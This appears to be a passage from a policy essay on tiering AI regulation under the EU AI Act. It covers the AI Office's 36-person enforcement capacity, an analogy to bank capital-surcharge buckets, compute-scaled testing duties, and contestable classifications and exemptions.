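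Detail can also save money. An encyclopedia chapter on FindLaw that follows Kaplow's model gives the example of tax law, where people use complicated schemes to get around simple rules. If a more detailed rule stops the schemes, people may spend less overall, even after paying to learn it. For AI, this favors more detailed definitions, such as how to count a teacher model's compute or when several versions count as one model. These details make an existing threshold harder to evade, and they don't require a new one.

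### Thirty-six evaluators

The EU has limited capacity to apply its tiers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, test models and request access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

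Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would be above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2026. That is about one member of the unit for every two models, not counting models below the threshold that might deserve designation. The office also has to read the answers to its formal requests for information. The first requests, in August, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on EU rules, found them less simple than the title suggested.

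*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech report, says that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030. It predicts that until the team grows, enforcement will depend on complaints rather than systematic coverage of all companies. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported further criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even 160 people might be too few, since that would be about one person per model if Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right.

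An extra tier can reduce the office's work, so its small size doesn't necessarily limit it to two. Suppose a full review of a model takes one person a year, and a light check takes a twentieth of that. Full reviews of all 77 models would need 77 person-years, more than twice what the unit has. If the office fully reviewed only the 15 most advanced models and gave the other 62 a light check, it would need about 18. Even if ten providers disputed their tier and each dispute took three person-months, the total would be under 21 person-years.

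The saving comes from moving most models out of the most demanding tier. A new tier that gave safety duties to models now in the lower tier would add work, because the office would have to check companies that currently owe it little more than paperwork. A regulator's capacity therefore limits how many models it can watch closely and how many disputes it can handle, more than how many tiers it can run.

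### Capital buckets for banks

Bank regulators already run a system with five tiers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, lists the banks whose failure would most damage the world economy and sorts them into "buckets". A bank in a higher bucket must hold more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The extra capital, called a surcharge, is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

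The score covers five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a bank divides its figure for each indicator by a worldwide total, multiplies by a weight, and expresses the sum of the results in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

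Suppose a bank's shares of the worldwide totals are 5 percent for size, 4 for links, 2 for being hard to replace, 3 for complexity and 1 for cross-border activity. The average is 3 percent, so its score is 300. A bank joins the list at 130 and moves up a bucket for every 100 points above that.

The table combines the Federal Reserve's scale with the list of November 25, 2026, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

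| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The invented bank is in the second bucket, so if it has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, its surcharge is $15 billion. If its score rises from 329 to 330, the surcharge jumps to $20 billion, although the bank is hardly any more dangerous.

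Banks respond to such jumps. They calculate many of the indicators from their position on December 31, and some banks report lower amounts then than at other times, according to research cited by the Federal Reserve. On average, the biggest American banks cut their holdings of certain derivatives at year-end by more than other banks do. These changes can also disrupt trading in some markets.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changes to the American version, which also uses a second scoring method and applies whichever surcharge is higher. Banks would report averages of daily or monthly figures for many indicators, so cutting a figure for one day would barely help. The bands would also be narrower, with steps of 0.1 percentage points according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). For the invented bank, crossing a line would cost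 $1 billion instead of $5 billion. Regulators found five tiers too coarse and proposed many more, but the extra tiers would add little work because the score already exists.

The American system also shows how a fixed scale can become outdated. The second scoring method multiplies dollar amounts by coefficients that haven't changed since 2015. Between late 2019 and late 2024, the scores of the eight largest American banks rose 18 percent under this method but fell 3 percent under the method based on worldwide totals. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the difference to economic growth and inflation, and wants to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for GDP growth.

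According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a bank that moves up a bucket has about 14 months before the higher surcharge applies. This gives it time to raise capital. BNP Paribas moved up in 2026, so it should have until January 2028. When a bank moves down, the lower surcharge applies at once unless national authorities delay it. For AI, the timing should probably be reversed, because a newly dangerous model can do harm within weeks, while keeping strict safeguards a few months too long usually does less harm.

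Tiers are easier to run in banking than in AI for two other reasons. Only 29 banks are on the list, the same ones as in 2025, and two changed buckets. The main duty that varies by bucket is a number, which regulators can set as finely as they like. The other duties don't vary by bucket. According to the Financial Stability Board, every bank on the list must plan for its own failure, undergo regular reviews of that plan and meet higher standards for managing risk. So even in banking, most duties depend only on whether a bank is on the list, and only the one that is easy to scale has five levels.

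### Precision without more tiers

AI regulators could use the same approach for duties they can express as numbers, such as days of outside testing or the frequency of reports. Suppose a model trained with *C* operations needs this many days of expert testing:

20 + 40 × log₁₀(*C*/10^25)

That is 20 days at the EU's threshold, 60 at 10^26 FLOP and about 99 for a model with the compute Epoch estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Two ways of counting compute that differ by a factor of 1.4 give results about six days apart. If the number of days instead jumped from 20 to 60 at 10^26 FLOP, the same discrepancy could make a difference of 40 days. The gradual rule also removes most of the incentive to trim a training run, because cutting compute by 6 percent saves a developer about one day.

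In the earlier example with measurement error, duties that followed the measured risk exactly would have a mean squared mismatch of *e*²/3, or 0.0033, which is lower than with even ten tiers. But a gradual rule still has every weakness of the measure it uses. Some duties also can't be gradual, since a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't.

The right to contest a classification suits these yes-or-no duties better. In the two-tier example, a line at 0.5 wrongly places 2.5 percent of models in the upper tier and misses another 2.5 percent that belong there. If the regulator adds a safety margin by lowering the line for measured risk to 0.4, it catches every model whose true risk is above 0.5, but it wrongly includes 10 percent of all models. The providers of those models can then leave the upper tier by presenting better evidence. This makes the companies, which know their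 models best, responsible for gathering the evidence.

A provider that contests its classification has to offer better evidence than the original measurement. Otherwise, it could repeat a noisy test until it gets a low score and use that score to avoid a higher tier. Contesting a classification also favors companies that can afford lawyers and testers. A start-up might accept duties that shouldn't apply to it because arguing costs more, so the regulator would need a cheap procedure for simple cases.

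Exemptions from single duties are even more targeted. The Act already lets financial institutions use their existing governance systems to meet much of its quality management requirement. Hacker and colleagues call this a rare success, and it addresses part of N26's complaint without moving the bank to a different level or reducing its customers' protection. Kolain, who opposed extra risk categories, suggested that any delay, if needed, should be limited to two years of lenient enforcement for small and medium-sized companies.

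Every exemption still needs a definition, and companies will argue about that as well. Civil society groups in the Bertelsmann study feared that the Act's existing filters for high-risk systems would let companies use classification to avoid the rules. That danger is lower when an exemption depends on a fact a regulator can easily check, such as whether a company already holds a banking license, than when it depends on the company's own view of its risk.
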